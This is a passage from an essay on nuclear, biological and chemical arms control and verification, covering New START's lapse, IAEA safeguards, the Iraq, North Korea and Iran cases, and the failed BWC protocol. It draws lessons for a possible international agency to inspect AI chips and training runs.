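Inspectors made 328 visits before the pandemic stopped them in March 2020. Russia refused to let them resume in 2022, after invading Ukraine, and suspended its participation in February 2023, though it said it would still respect the limits. The United States then stopped sharing much of its own data. The State Department still reported with high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2023, though it may have slightly exceeded the one on warheads. The limits outlasted the inspections by almost six years because each side still had its satellites and neither had much to gain from a small violation. But the suspension showed that a dispute over something else can easily end inspections.

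New START could be extended only once, and the parties used that extension in 2021. Before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, President Putin offered to keep to its limits for another year if the United States did the same. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington was not interested and wanted a better agreement that included China. Two days after the expiry, Lewis and Stein's podcast *(Just Like) New START is Over* (2026) discussed reports of a handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months.

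When the six months ended, the two countries were holding no talks, and Kommersant's source said Moscow saw no point in making more proposals. In July, Russia's envoy in Geneva, Gennady Gatilov, had complained that the United States was ready to load stored warheads onto its missiles and convert some aircraft back to carrying nuclear weapons. *Гатилов* (Mamrov, 2026), a Russian state television report of his complaint, gives only Moscow's side. In September the Kremlin said talks should have started "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*).

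On 19 November 2026 Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) notes that their joint statement contained no steps towards limits. The three leaders also set no timetable, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

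The obstacle, similar to the one in 1964, is that a freeze would leave China far behind. China has just over 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each believed to have more than 5,000, according to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). Trump said that when he asks the Chinese to stop building, they ask whether he will give up 2,000 weapons, which he called "a hard thing". Xi showed one small sign of movement before the summit by not repeating China's usual condition that the other two countries make deep cuts before it joins any talks, as the Arms Control Association points out.

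### Safety help between rivals

Washington and Moscow also helped each other avoid accidents, misjudgements and theft. This cooperation did not require either side to give up a weapon it wanted, but each still had to decide what to reveal.

The simplest example is the American decision to tell the Soviets about permissive action links, the locks on nuclear weapons. John McNaughton, a senior Pentagon lawyer, described the locks in a public speech in December 1962. The Americans shared the idea and the basic principles but kept the codes and detailed engineering to themselves. It is hard to know how much the Soviets learned, since they had their own reasons to keep tight control of their weapons.

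The United States was later less willing to share this technology. When China asked for help with such locks in the early 1990s, the Clinton administration refused because it thought helping would reveal too much about American warheads. The more closely a safety device is built into a weapon, the more an explanation of the device reveals about the weapon. The same is likely to be true of AI, where some safety methods also make a model more useful.

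The joint verification experiment of 1988 solved a different problem, which was how to measure the power of underground tests. In 1974 the two countries had signed a treaty limiting these tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States had not ratified it, because American officials doubted that they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. They wanted to bury a cable close to the bomb and measure how fast the shock wave crushed it, which would show how powerful the explosion was. The Soviets preferred distant seismometers, which would keep foreigners away from their test sites.

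The two governments settled the argument by trying both methods. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The cable could also pick up electrical signals that gave clues to a bomb's design, so the rules both governments agreed to in 1990 let the host block these signals. The treaty came into force that December, 16 years after it was signed.

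Private scientists had prepared the way. In 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, set up seismometers near the Soviet test site under an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences. Researchers could do something similar for AI by testing each other's monitoring equipment in data centres that run no secret work.

The largest programme began in late 1991, as the Soviet Union fell apart, when Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar urged Congress to set aside $400 million to help secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, and it did. Under the programme, which became known as Cooperative Threat Reduction, the United States paid to cut up missiles, bombers and submarines. It also supplied secure railway cars, containers and fences to protect warheads from theft. Over two decades the programme helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads. By the end of 1996, Ukraine,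 Belarus and Kazakhstan had returned to Russia all the Soviet weapons they had inherited.

American officials wanted to see what their money was buying, but Russia kept them out of some warhead storage sites for years. A separate exchange between the two countries' weapons scientists, which ran from 1994 to 2005, went more smoothly. The scientists agreed on security rules in advance and discussed procedures and general techniques instead of particular designs. American and Chinese laboratories began a similar exchange in 1994, but it ended in 1999 after a congressional report accused China of stealing nuclear secrets. Russia ended most of the remaining threat reduction work by the end of 2014, after relations collapsed over Ukraine.

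Both sides had a strong interest in keeping warheads away from terrorists, and the equivalent for AI might be keeping dangerous models away from criminals. But Cooperative Threat Reduction is a poor precedent for a race between equals. Russia was nearly bankrupt, the United States was paying, and neither thought the other was about to overtake it. The weapon locks and the joint experiment are better evidence, because the two sides were still competing at the time.

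### How much difference the treaties made

Perkovich recalls an old complaint that countries can get arms control only when they get along so well that they do not need it. Modern sceptics add that the nuclear treaties came after the two sides had reached parity, limited what neither side much wanted, failed to stop cheating and have mostly lapsed.

Parity was certainly important in 1972, but the two countries also reached agreements without it. In 1963 the American arsenal was several times larger than the Soviet one, and they still banned most kinds of nuclear test. In 1987 they had very different numbers of intermediate-range missiles and agreed to destroy them all. The type of limit seems to matter. A freeze at existing levels preserves the leader's advantage, so the other side has little reason to accept one until it has caught up. An equal ceiling or a complete ban doesn't have this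 problem, though the leader may object. Proposals to freeze AI at its current level are closer to the failed offer of 1964.

The complaint that the treaties limited only what neither side wanted is about half right. The test ban allowed the tests that weapons designers needed, and SALT I allowed both countries to add warheads. American presidents also won support for treaties by promising money for other weapons. Senator Stuart Symington, a former secretary of the air force, protested in 1972 that the SALT talks were putting pressure on Congress to spend more on arms. But the treaties also limited weapons that the governments did want. Melvin Laird, Nixon's defense secretary, wanted missile defences, yet under the ABM Treaty the United States built only one site and closed it in 1976. Many of the missiles destroyed under the 1987 INF Treaty were almost new.

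The Soviet Union built a large radar at Krasnoyarsk in violation of the ABM Treaty, then admitted the violation and tore the radar down. Russia later deployed a missile that the INF Treaty banned. American intelligence found the missile even though the treaty's inspections had ended in 2001, but years of complaints did not persuade Russia to give it up. The United States had by then left the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying with it. Perkovich observes that Russia has tended to cheat on agreements and the United States to withdraw from them. He suggests that cheating can indicate that the balance of power has shifted and the terms need revising.

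This record partly supports Dodge and Hochberg, who expect autocracies to cheat. But no known violation of these treaties gave anyone a decisive lead, which fits Aschenbrenner's point that there is little to gain from cheating when arsenals are large. If he is also right that hidden work on AI could give one side a decisive lead, the parties to an AI treaty would have to detect violations much faster than the parties to the INF Treaty did.

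The treaties deserve only some of the credit for the arsenal reductions that their defenders cite. According to Perkovich, the arsenals fell from about 31,000 American and 40,000 Soviet warheads to roughly 4,000 each, or by about 90%. (Higher current figures probably include retired warheads awaiting dismantlement.) None of the treaties required either side to dismantle a warhead. The American stockpile peaked in the 1960s, before any treaty limited it, and most of the Soviet reduction came as the Cold War ended. In 1991 Presidents Bush and Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons through parallel announcements, without a treaty or inspections.

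The best evidence that the treaties mattered is therefore narrower. The two countries stopped testing in the open air, did without large missile defences for 30 years, and destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. It is hard to believe they would have done all of that without the treaties. The ABM Treaty lasted 30 years and the INF Treaty 31, which would be a very long time for an AI agreement. Perkovich also thinks the old complaint is only partly right about cause and effect, because working on limits can itself improve relations.

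Rivals can also work out how to monitor a treaty before they agree to one. In 1976 an international disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to study how countries could jointly detect underground nuclear tests. Its members, who came from both sides of the Cold War, spent two decades designing a worldwide network of seismic stations and running trials of it. Much of the technical work was therefore ready when governments negotiated a complete test ban in the 1990s. The treaty has never come into force, because the United States and several other countries have not ratified it, but the network operates and has detected all six of North Korea's declared tests.

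Like Sandia's work on the factory gate, this work began before anyone could be sure of a treaty. It did not create the political will for one, but once that will existed, diplomats did not have to wait for the engineers. The Group of Scientific Experts is an imperfect model for AI, as Daley notes, because its members worked within an established system of arms control. A method for detecting today's training runs could also be out of date in two years, whereas the physics of an underground explosion did not change during the group's 20 years of work.

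## The Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspectors

In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of a treaty to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons, nearly five years before they limited any of their own missiles. The United States had already dropped a plan for a NATO fleet with jointly controlled nuclear missiles, which Moscow feared would give West Germany a say over nuclear weapons. The drafts left the article on inspections blank because the two sides had not yet agreed on it. They had filled it in by January 1968, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) opened for signature that July.

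### The bargain of 1968

The treaty divides countries by whether they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. The five that had (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) may keep their weapons but promise not to help others acquire them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member gives up nuclear weapons and lets the IAEA check its nuclear material. In return it has a right to civilian nuclear technology, which the more advanced members promise to help supply. Any member can leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its "supreme interests". The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026).

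Inspections are also unequal, and inspectors see least of the nuclear work in countries that have nuclear weapons. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that in the five recognised nuclear states the agency drew conclusions only about selected facilities, under voluntary agreements. In India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, it checks only particular sites and materials.

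A preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager (2022), *The IAEA Solution*, uses a mathematical model to explain why the laggard in a technology race might agree to hold back in return for technology. The laggard would refuse money to stay out of the race, because it would foresee that the leader would have no reason to keep paying once far enough ahead. If the leader shares some of its discoveries instead, the laggard stays close enough to restart the race, so the leader has a reason to keep its word. When the prize for winning is large, this works only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large.

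The model fits the NPT only loosely, since most of its members could not have built a bomb in 1968 and had no race to restart. The two superpowers gave up little that they wanted and gained a world with fewer nuclear rivals. Their cooperation is good evidence that enemies can work together to keep a dangerous technology from others, but much weaker evidence of whether they will restrain themselves.

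### How inspectors check

Safeguards start from an estimate of how much material a country would need for one bomb. The IAEA (2022) calls this a "significant quantity" in its safeguards glossary, and sets it at 8 kg of plutonium or, in highly enriched uranium, 25 kg of uranium-235. Uranium-235 is the form of uranium that sustains a chain reaction. It makes up less than 1% of natural uranium, about 3 to 5% of the fuel in most power stations and about 90% of the uranium in a typical weapon. Uranium is "highly enriched" if at least 20% of it is uranium-235. The quantities are not especially cautious, because the Nagasaki bomb contained only about 6 kg of plutonium.

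The agency also needs a deadline for detecting stolen material. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes a cheating state has already built and tested everything else it needs for a bomb, including secret workshops for making the parts. Inspectors then have roughly as long as the state needs to turn the stolen material into those parts. For highly enriched uranium in a pure compound, this takes one to three weeks, and inspectors aim to detect a theft within a month. They allow three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, which a state would first have to separate, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

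Suppose a store holds 100 identical containers, each with 5 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. That is 500 kg, or enough for 20 bombs. The operator reports every delivery and shipment, so inspectors can calculate what should be there:

missing material = opening stock + deliveries − shipments − closing stock

If ten containers arrive during the month and ten leave, there should still be 500 kg. A closing stock of 475 kg would mean that enough material for a bomb was missing.

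But the operator could empty some containers and leave them on the shelf. To steal 25 kg this way, it would have to empty five. Inspectors who measured 20 containers at random would have about a 68% chance of picking at least one of the five, and measuring 45 would raise that to 95%. Measuring that many every month would be slow, so the inspectors put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each container they have measured and point a camera at the door. On the next visit they can check the seals and the recordings, then measure the new containers and a few of the old ones. The agency calls this maintaining "continuity of knowledge". If a camera fails or someone breaks a seal, the inspectors have to measure again.

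The method works less well in a plant that handles liquids and powders. If a plant processed 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measured it to within 1%, the uncertainty would be 80 kg, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend more on cameras, sensors and frequent visits. At any type of plant, accounting cannot reveal material that the operator never declared.

### Why there are nine nuclear states instead of 25

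At a press conference in March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy said he could imagine a world in the 1970s with "15 or 20 or 25" nuclear nations (Gard 2012, *JFK's Nuclear Proliferation Warnings*). Today there are nine: the five recognised by the treaty, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Stafford and Trager estimate that about 40 countries are capable of building nuclear weapons.

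North Korea is the only country that joined the treaty without nuclear weapons and went on to build them. That record is impressive, but it may partly reflect which countries joined, since those that did not want a bomb had the least reason to stay out. Sweden, for example, seriously studied nuclear weapons in the 1950s and 1960s but had largely given up the idea before it signed. A bomb programme would have taken money from its conventional forces, and many Swedes opposed it.

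American protection and pressure explain other cases better. South Korea and Taiwan, which depended on the United States for security, pursued nuclear weapons in the 1970s although they had signed the treaty. Washington made South Korea cancel the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium, and in 1988 it forced Taiwan to close a reactor after a senior Taiwanese scientist defected with evidence of secret work. The treaty gave Washington a legal standard to cite, but the threat of losing American protection probably mattered more.

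The superpowers sometimes applied this pressure together. In 1977 a Soviet satellite found what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, American satellites confirmed the finding, and diplomatic pressure led South Africa to abandon the site. South Africa still built six bombs, then dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

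The treaty probably mattered most to countries that would forgo the bomb if their neighbours did. Argentina and Brazil, long-standing rivals with secret enrichment plants, set up a joint agency in 1991 to inspect each other, and both later joined the NPT. They had just returned to civilian rule and trusted each other more than they had under military rule, so inspections were only part of the reason for their restraint. Stafford and Trager think civilian nuclear help was also an important factor in persuading Egypt and Ukraine to do without nuclear weapons.

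These explanations overlap too much to measure separately, but together they suggest that inspections work best on governments that already have other reasons to comply. An AI treaty would have no obvious substitute for the American alliances, because no outside power can offer the United States or China protection in return for restraint.

### Atoms for Peace and the spread of weapons skills

The 1968 bargain rewarded countries with civilian nuclear technology that could also help them build a bomb. Under Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme, the United States trained foreign scientists, exported research reactors and published much of what it knew about separating plutonium. The Soviet Union, Canada and France also ran export programmes.

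India is the clearest case. Canada supplied a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for it, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974 India exploded a device made with plutonium from that reactor and called it a "peaceful nuclear explosion". North Korea's scientists learned on a Soviet research reactor. Pakistan got its centrifuge designs from the engineer A. Q. Khan, who copied them while working for a contractor to a European enrichment company. He later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

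Stafford and Trager acknowledge the charge that civilian aid spread weapons technology but still regard the treaty as a success. Both can be true, because the aid made bombs easier to build, while the conditions attached to it gave suppliers influence and gave inspectors a reason to be there. After the Indian test, the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and became much more careful about selling plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, but they kept selling power reactors and the low-enriched fuel to run them. The Indian case supports Dodge and Hochberg's warning about shared technology, though it also suggests that much depends on which technology the partners share.

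### Iraq's hidden programme

Iraq was a member of the NPT, and inspectors visited its main nuclear centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year without finding anything missing. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much wider powers from the UN Security Council discovered that Iraq had been trying to enrich uranium by several methods, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha. After invading Kuwait, Iraq had also planned to take highly enriched fuel from its inspected reactors and quickly make one bomb.

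The earlier inspectors had done their job correctly, which was to check only the material that Iraq declared. Bytchkov and Carlson (2024) find that the most significant changes to the safeguards system came after 1991 and altered the whole approach to verification. Inspectors began to assess a country's entire nuclear programme, using satellite images, open publications and microscopic traces of uranium collected on cotton swabs.

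Two legal changes supported this. Under the old rules, a country normally had to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material arrived. In the early 1990s, the IAEA began asking for the design as soon as a government decided to build. In 1997, its board approved the Additional Protocol, under which countries report on more of their nuclear industry, such as mines, research and equipment manufacturing. Inspectors can also visit undeclared locations, usually with 24 hours' notice.

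The protocol is voluntary. About 140 countries have brought it into force, but some of those that worry inspectors most have not. The protocol took six years to negotiate after the discoveries in Iraq, even though nobody disputed what had gone wrong. Inspectors for AI would have to adapt much faster.

### North Korea leaves

North Korea joined the treaty in 1985 but did not accept safeguards until 1992. It then declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion, but the IAEA's chemical analysis indicated that it had separated plutonium several times. The United States gave the agency satellite images of two suspected waste sites. When the agency asked to inspect the sites in 1993, North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

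North Korea suspended its withdrawal from the treaty one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it promised the United States it would freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium as well. North Korea expelled the inspectors, left the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

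The inspectors caught North Korea's cheating early, with a handful of samples, but could not make anyone act on it. An attack risked a war that would have devastated Seoul, and China did not want its neighbour to collapse. NPT members have since discussed requiring countries that leave to give up equipment they acquired for peaceful use, but have never agreed on a binding rule. A member can still use the treaty to acquire most of what it needs for a bomb, then withdraw with three months' notice.

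### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran's safeguards agreement dates from 1974. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was building a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, and years of negotiations and sanctions followed. In 2015 Iran agreed with six powers, including the United States, Russia and China, to limit its enrichment and accept unusually close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018, while the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying. Iran began to exceed the limits the next year and cut back the monitoring in February 2021. In June 2022 it removed the remaining cameras and other equipment that the agency used to monitor the deal. The IAEA (2025) reported that it had lost track of Iran's centrifuge production and could never reconstruct the record.

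By June 2025, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60%. At 60%, that would contain about 265 kg of uranium-235, or between 10 and 11 significant quantities. On 12 June the agency's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which inspectors planned to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that morning, the United States joined in on 22 June, and the agency withdrew its inspectors.

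Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants Iran was known to be operating. The strikes also left the agency unable to say where the 440.9 kg of uranium is, though inspectors had previously measured nearly all of it. The guidelines call for monthly checks on such material, but by November 2026 inspectors had not checked it for 17 months.

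Inspections partly recovered in the autumn of 2025. In September Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on inspection procedures for every declared site. In November the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board that inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites (IAEA, 2025). Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the board passed a resolution demanding more information. In February 2026 the agency saw regular traffic in satellite images of the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored some of the uranium. It asked to inspect the tunnels, but Iran refused. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February.

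In June 2026 Washington and Tehran signed a 14-point memorandum on ending the war, and Grossi said inspections would resume, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026). But Tehran insisted on keeping important sites closed until a final deal, The Jerusalem Post reported in *IAEA says US-Iran deal gives inspectors access to Iran*. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, the agency inspected only the undamaged power station at Bushehr. It still did not know exactly where the new Isfahan plant was, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

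Iran argues that it cannot open its sites while the American president threatens to bomb them. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme and stressed that the agency's information must stay confidential, according to the Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency said that holding Tehran responsible for the lost monitoring meant blaming the victim, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and point out that nothing technical prevents a visit.

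The threat of attack is a plausible reason for refusing inspectors access today, because their report on surviving equipment would also be a list of targets. It cannot explain why Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021, or why the agency had been asking about undeclared material since 2019. Some Iranian politicians now want to leave the NPT. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) covers that debate, and Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Fars* (2026) quotes the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee as saying that parliament would quickly pass a withdrawal law if the leadership decided to leave.

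The episode is also a warning for Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept inspections of their AI projects. Carrying out such a threat in Iran set back enrichment but left the attackers knowing less about the material they feared most.

### The 2026 review conference

NPT members meet about every five years to review the treaty. The conference of April and May 2026 ended without an agreed document, as did those of 2015 and 2022. Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, trace the final impasse largely to a sentence saying that Iran could never seek or acquire nuclear weapons. The American delegation insisted on the sentence, but Iran rejected it and wanted the document to condemn the attacks on its inspected sites, as an earlier draft had. According to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament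 looks even further away* (2026), the conference president then proposed that members at least agree on a better way to review the treaty, but Russia, China and Iran blocked this.

Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear states quarrelled about one another's arsenals but worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the drafts. Disarmament is the part of the 1968 bargain that other members complain about most. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026), Kimball describes support for the treaty as strong in words but weak in follow-through.

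A failed conference changes no one's legal obligations, and inspections continue in nearly every member state. The immediate damage is that countries without nuclear weapons become less willing to accept new burdens, such as the Additional Protocol, when nuclear-armed countries will not discuss their own.

### An "IAEA for AI"

In May 2023 three leaders of OpenAI wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence. The following month the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, said he was open to the idea. Supporters usually imagine an agency that would inspect large computing sites, check compliance with safety standards and perhaps enforce limits on training. The comparison with the IAEA works much better for AI chips than for AI models.

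| | Bomb material | Advanced AI chips | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can make it | Few countries, in specialised plants | Very few companies | Many companies, though few at the frontier |
| Copying | Impossible | Impossible | Quick and cheap |
| Evidence of theft | A gap in the accounts | A gap in the accounts | Possibly none, because the original stays where it was |
| Civilian use | Rare | Wide | Very wide |

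The case for such an agency rests on the second column. Inspectors could count chips, seal equipment and compare a company's records with its suppliers', much as they do with uranium. The one-month deadline for detecting stolen uranium might also be short enough to catch a training run that takes several months. Exporters could also require inspections as a condition of selling chips, as the Nuclear Suppliers Group does for nuclear equipment.

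Supporters can point out that nuclear inspectors already work around trade secrets. In the early 1980s six countries, including the main owners of centrifuge technology, agreed with the IAEA on how inspectors could enter enrichment halls at short notice without learning how the machines worked. The rules limited what inspectors could look at but let them check that nobody had rearranged the machines to make bomb material. AI companies could negotiate something similar. A new agency would also not have to be perfect at the start, since the IAEA began with modest powers and gained stronger ones after Iraq exposed its weaknesses.

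Sceptics reply that the danger lies in AI models, and that chips are only a means of making them. Stealing a kilogram of plutonium leaves the store a kilogram short, but copying a model leaves the original in place. Inspectors cannot count or recover the copies once a model has been stolen or published.

Civilian use also makes AI harder to inspect than nuclear technology. Power stations burn fuel that is far below weapons grade, so inspectors can tell the two apart with a measurement. But the same AI model can help one customer repair software and another break into it. Vaynman and Volpe count the speed of conversion among the features that make military and civilian uses hard to tell apart, because a slow conversion gives outsiders time to notice. Uranium takes weeks to convert, while a user can switch a model from one task to the other with a single instruction. AI's wide use also makes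 the trade-off between transparency and security worse than it was for nuclear technology.

The terms of a bargain would also be harder to settle. Stafford and Trager observe that an almost finished nuclear weapon has little value, while progress in AI brings benefits at every step. A country could give up the bomb and still have nuclear power, but giving up frontier AI would mean giving up the commercial product as well, so the country would want a great deal in return. The United States could offer chips or access to its models, but it currently restricts both to slow China down. A country that can download a strong Chinese model for free also has less need of such an offer.

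These objections apply more strongly to an agency that tries to control models already in circulation than to one that counts chips and checks very large training runs. Even the second kind would require the United States and China to accept more inspection than the nuclear powers ever did. The NPT lets the five recognised nuclear states choose which of their facilities the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect. An AI agency with similar rules could help the United States and China keep dangerous systems away from everyone else without restricting their own race to build them.

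## The bans on biological and chemical weapons

Chemistry and biotechnology, like AI, are used much more widely across the economy than nuclear technology. A plant that makes vaccines can also grow germs for a weapon, and factories that supply ink and plastics can make the ingredients of mustard gas. Governments have banned both kinds of weapon. Inspectors visit private factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, but the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors.

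### The Soviet programme

The biological convention forbids members to develop, make or keep germs and toxins except for peaceful or protective purposes. A laboratory may keep anthrax to test a vaccine, but not to fill a bomb. A member that suspects another of breaking the ban can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto an investigation.

The Soviet Union would not have accepted inspectors in 1972, and the United States saw little need for them. President Nixon had ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969, partly because his advisers thought the weapons had little military use. Reporters watched as the stocks were destroyed.

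The Soviet Union, by contrast, decided at about the same time to build a large new biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) dates the decision to between 1969 and 1971, so the work was already under way when the Soviet Union signed the convention in April 1972. Soviet biology had fallen far behind, and the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov won support for genetic engineering by presenting it as a source of new weapons.

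Many Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped working on biological weapons. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. The KGB told Soviet weapons scientists that the American work was continuing. The United States had encouraged this belief. *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes a disinformation campaign in the late 1960s that falsely implied the United States had a secret germ programme.

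The Soviet programme eventually included five military sites and nearly 50 other institutes and factories, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Many belonged to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian drug company. Zilinskas writes that the programme was more secret than the nuclear one, because it was about to become illegal, and that few people even on the General Staff knew of it. Diplomats who promise that their country is complying may therefore believe it.

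### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979, people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. When the news reached the West, the Soviet government said the victims had eaten infected meat. This was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and livestock had died too. But American satellite images showed roadblocks and what looked like decontamination trucks around Compound 19, a military biological site. American intelligence concluded that spores had escaped from it.

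This conclusion was correct, but it did not convince everyone. The CIA showed its evidence to Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long campaigned against germ weapons (Wampler and Blanton, 2001, *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*). He had doubts, partly because most of the reports were second-hand. The same agencies had accused Soviet allies of spraying a toxin known as "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, and that charge did not hold up. In 1989 Meselson told the Senate that the evidence from Sverdlovsk supported the Soviet account.

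He changed his mind after he was able to visit the city in 1992. The KGB had confiscated the hospital records, so his team relied on interviews, gravestones, notes pathologists had kept, and a list of families owed compensation. Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994), in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*, identified 77 victims, 66 of whom had died, and worked out where 66 of the 77 had probably spent their days in the first week of April. They placed 57 in a strip about 4 km long that ran south from Compound 19. Animals had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away. The wind had blown in that direction on 2 April but rarely during the rest of the month. Five victims who lived and worked elsewhere had attended army reserve classes next to Compound 19 that week.

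Infected meat could not explain this pattern, but the map did not show what the spores were for. Meselson's team estimated that less than a gram had escaped, an amount that might have come from permitted vaccine research. American weapons experts thought the amount must have been pounds. *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens* (Sahl, Pearson and colleagues, 2016) later found that the strain resembled natural ones and had no sign of genetic engineering, so even a sample of the germ would not have shown the spores' purpose.

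Two senior scientists from the Soviet programme, Vladimir Pasechnik and Ken Alibek, settled the question when they defected, in 1989 and 1992, and described its full extent. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party's chief in the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the convention. Under Vladimir Putin, Russian officials have gone back to denying it.

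Inspections had begun to help by then. In January 1991 American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites. At one they noticed dents in a chamber for testing explosives, and their hosts said a workman's hammer had made them. At another, a scientist mentioned work on smallpox, which his superiors then denied. These were strong clues but not proof. Alibek joined the Soviet experts who visited American sites that December, and came away convinced that the American programme had ended. The visits stopped in 1994, before outsiders had seen Russia's military laboratories.

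### Why the verification protocol collapsed

In 1995 members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol that would add inspections. By 2001 they had a draft of about 200 pages. Under the draft, countries would declare their biodefence programmes, their most secure laboratories and some of their vaccine plants. A small inspectorate would visit a few of these, chosen at random, with about two weeks' notice, and the host country would decide how much to show them. To investigate a suspicious site, the inspectors would need a majority vote of the treaty's governing council.

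The United States rejected the draft in July 2001 and said that no changes could make it acceptable. One reason was the risk to trade secrets. A biotechnology company's most valuable possession may be a microbe that it has spent years improving, and anyone who takes away a few cells on a swab can grow more.

Washington also wanted to protect its biodefence work, since inspectors might learn which germs American vaccines could not stop. That September the *New York Times* revealed some of this work. The CIA had built copies of a Soviet germ bomb, and a Pentagon team had assembled a small germ factory in Nevada from equipment bought on the open market, to see how easily terrorists could do the same. The United States had left both projects out of the annual reports that treaty members exchange. American officials considered the projects defensive, though they would probably have been alarmed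 to find similar ones in Russia or Iran.

The Nevada factory supported the third American objection, that inspectors would not catch cheats. A germ factory can be small, and its operators can clean it quickly. But American negotiators and drug companies had themselves strengthened this objection by pushing for weaker inspections. Other countries also had reservations; China and Iran, for example, wanted looser export controls on biological equipment. They never had to decide whether to accept the protocol, because the United States refused it and the talks did not resume.

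In 2022 members set up a working group that put verification back on the agenda. It did not finish in December 2025 as planned, according to Guthrie (2025), who writes daily reports on the talks. His *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (CBW Events, 2026) reports that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of the draft text by the end of the group's August 2026 session. At one point the United States and Iran both asked for more time to consider the same proposal, and they accepted a revised version that afternoon.

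The text is modest, however, and on verification it mostly sets out what future discussions might cover. It would also create one body to follow developments in science and another to support cooperation. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that countries still disagreed about when they may restrict exports of biological materials and equipment. The last session opened on 7 December 2026 with five working days to finish. The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that in a video message that day, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, reminded delegates that the convention provides no way to verify compliance. Whatever the delegates agree will go to a review conference in 2027.

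### How chemical inspections work

Negotiations on a chemical ban lasted from the late 1960s until 1992. In 1984 the United States proposed inspections of any site at any time. It backed away from the proposal after the Soviet Union accepted it and American officials considered what inspectors might see at their own secret sites. They had done much the same in the talks on intermediate-range missiles. Britain, meanwhile, had carried out practice inspections at its own military bases and found that a host could usually show that a site had no chemical weapons without revealing its other secrets.

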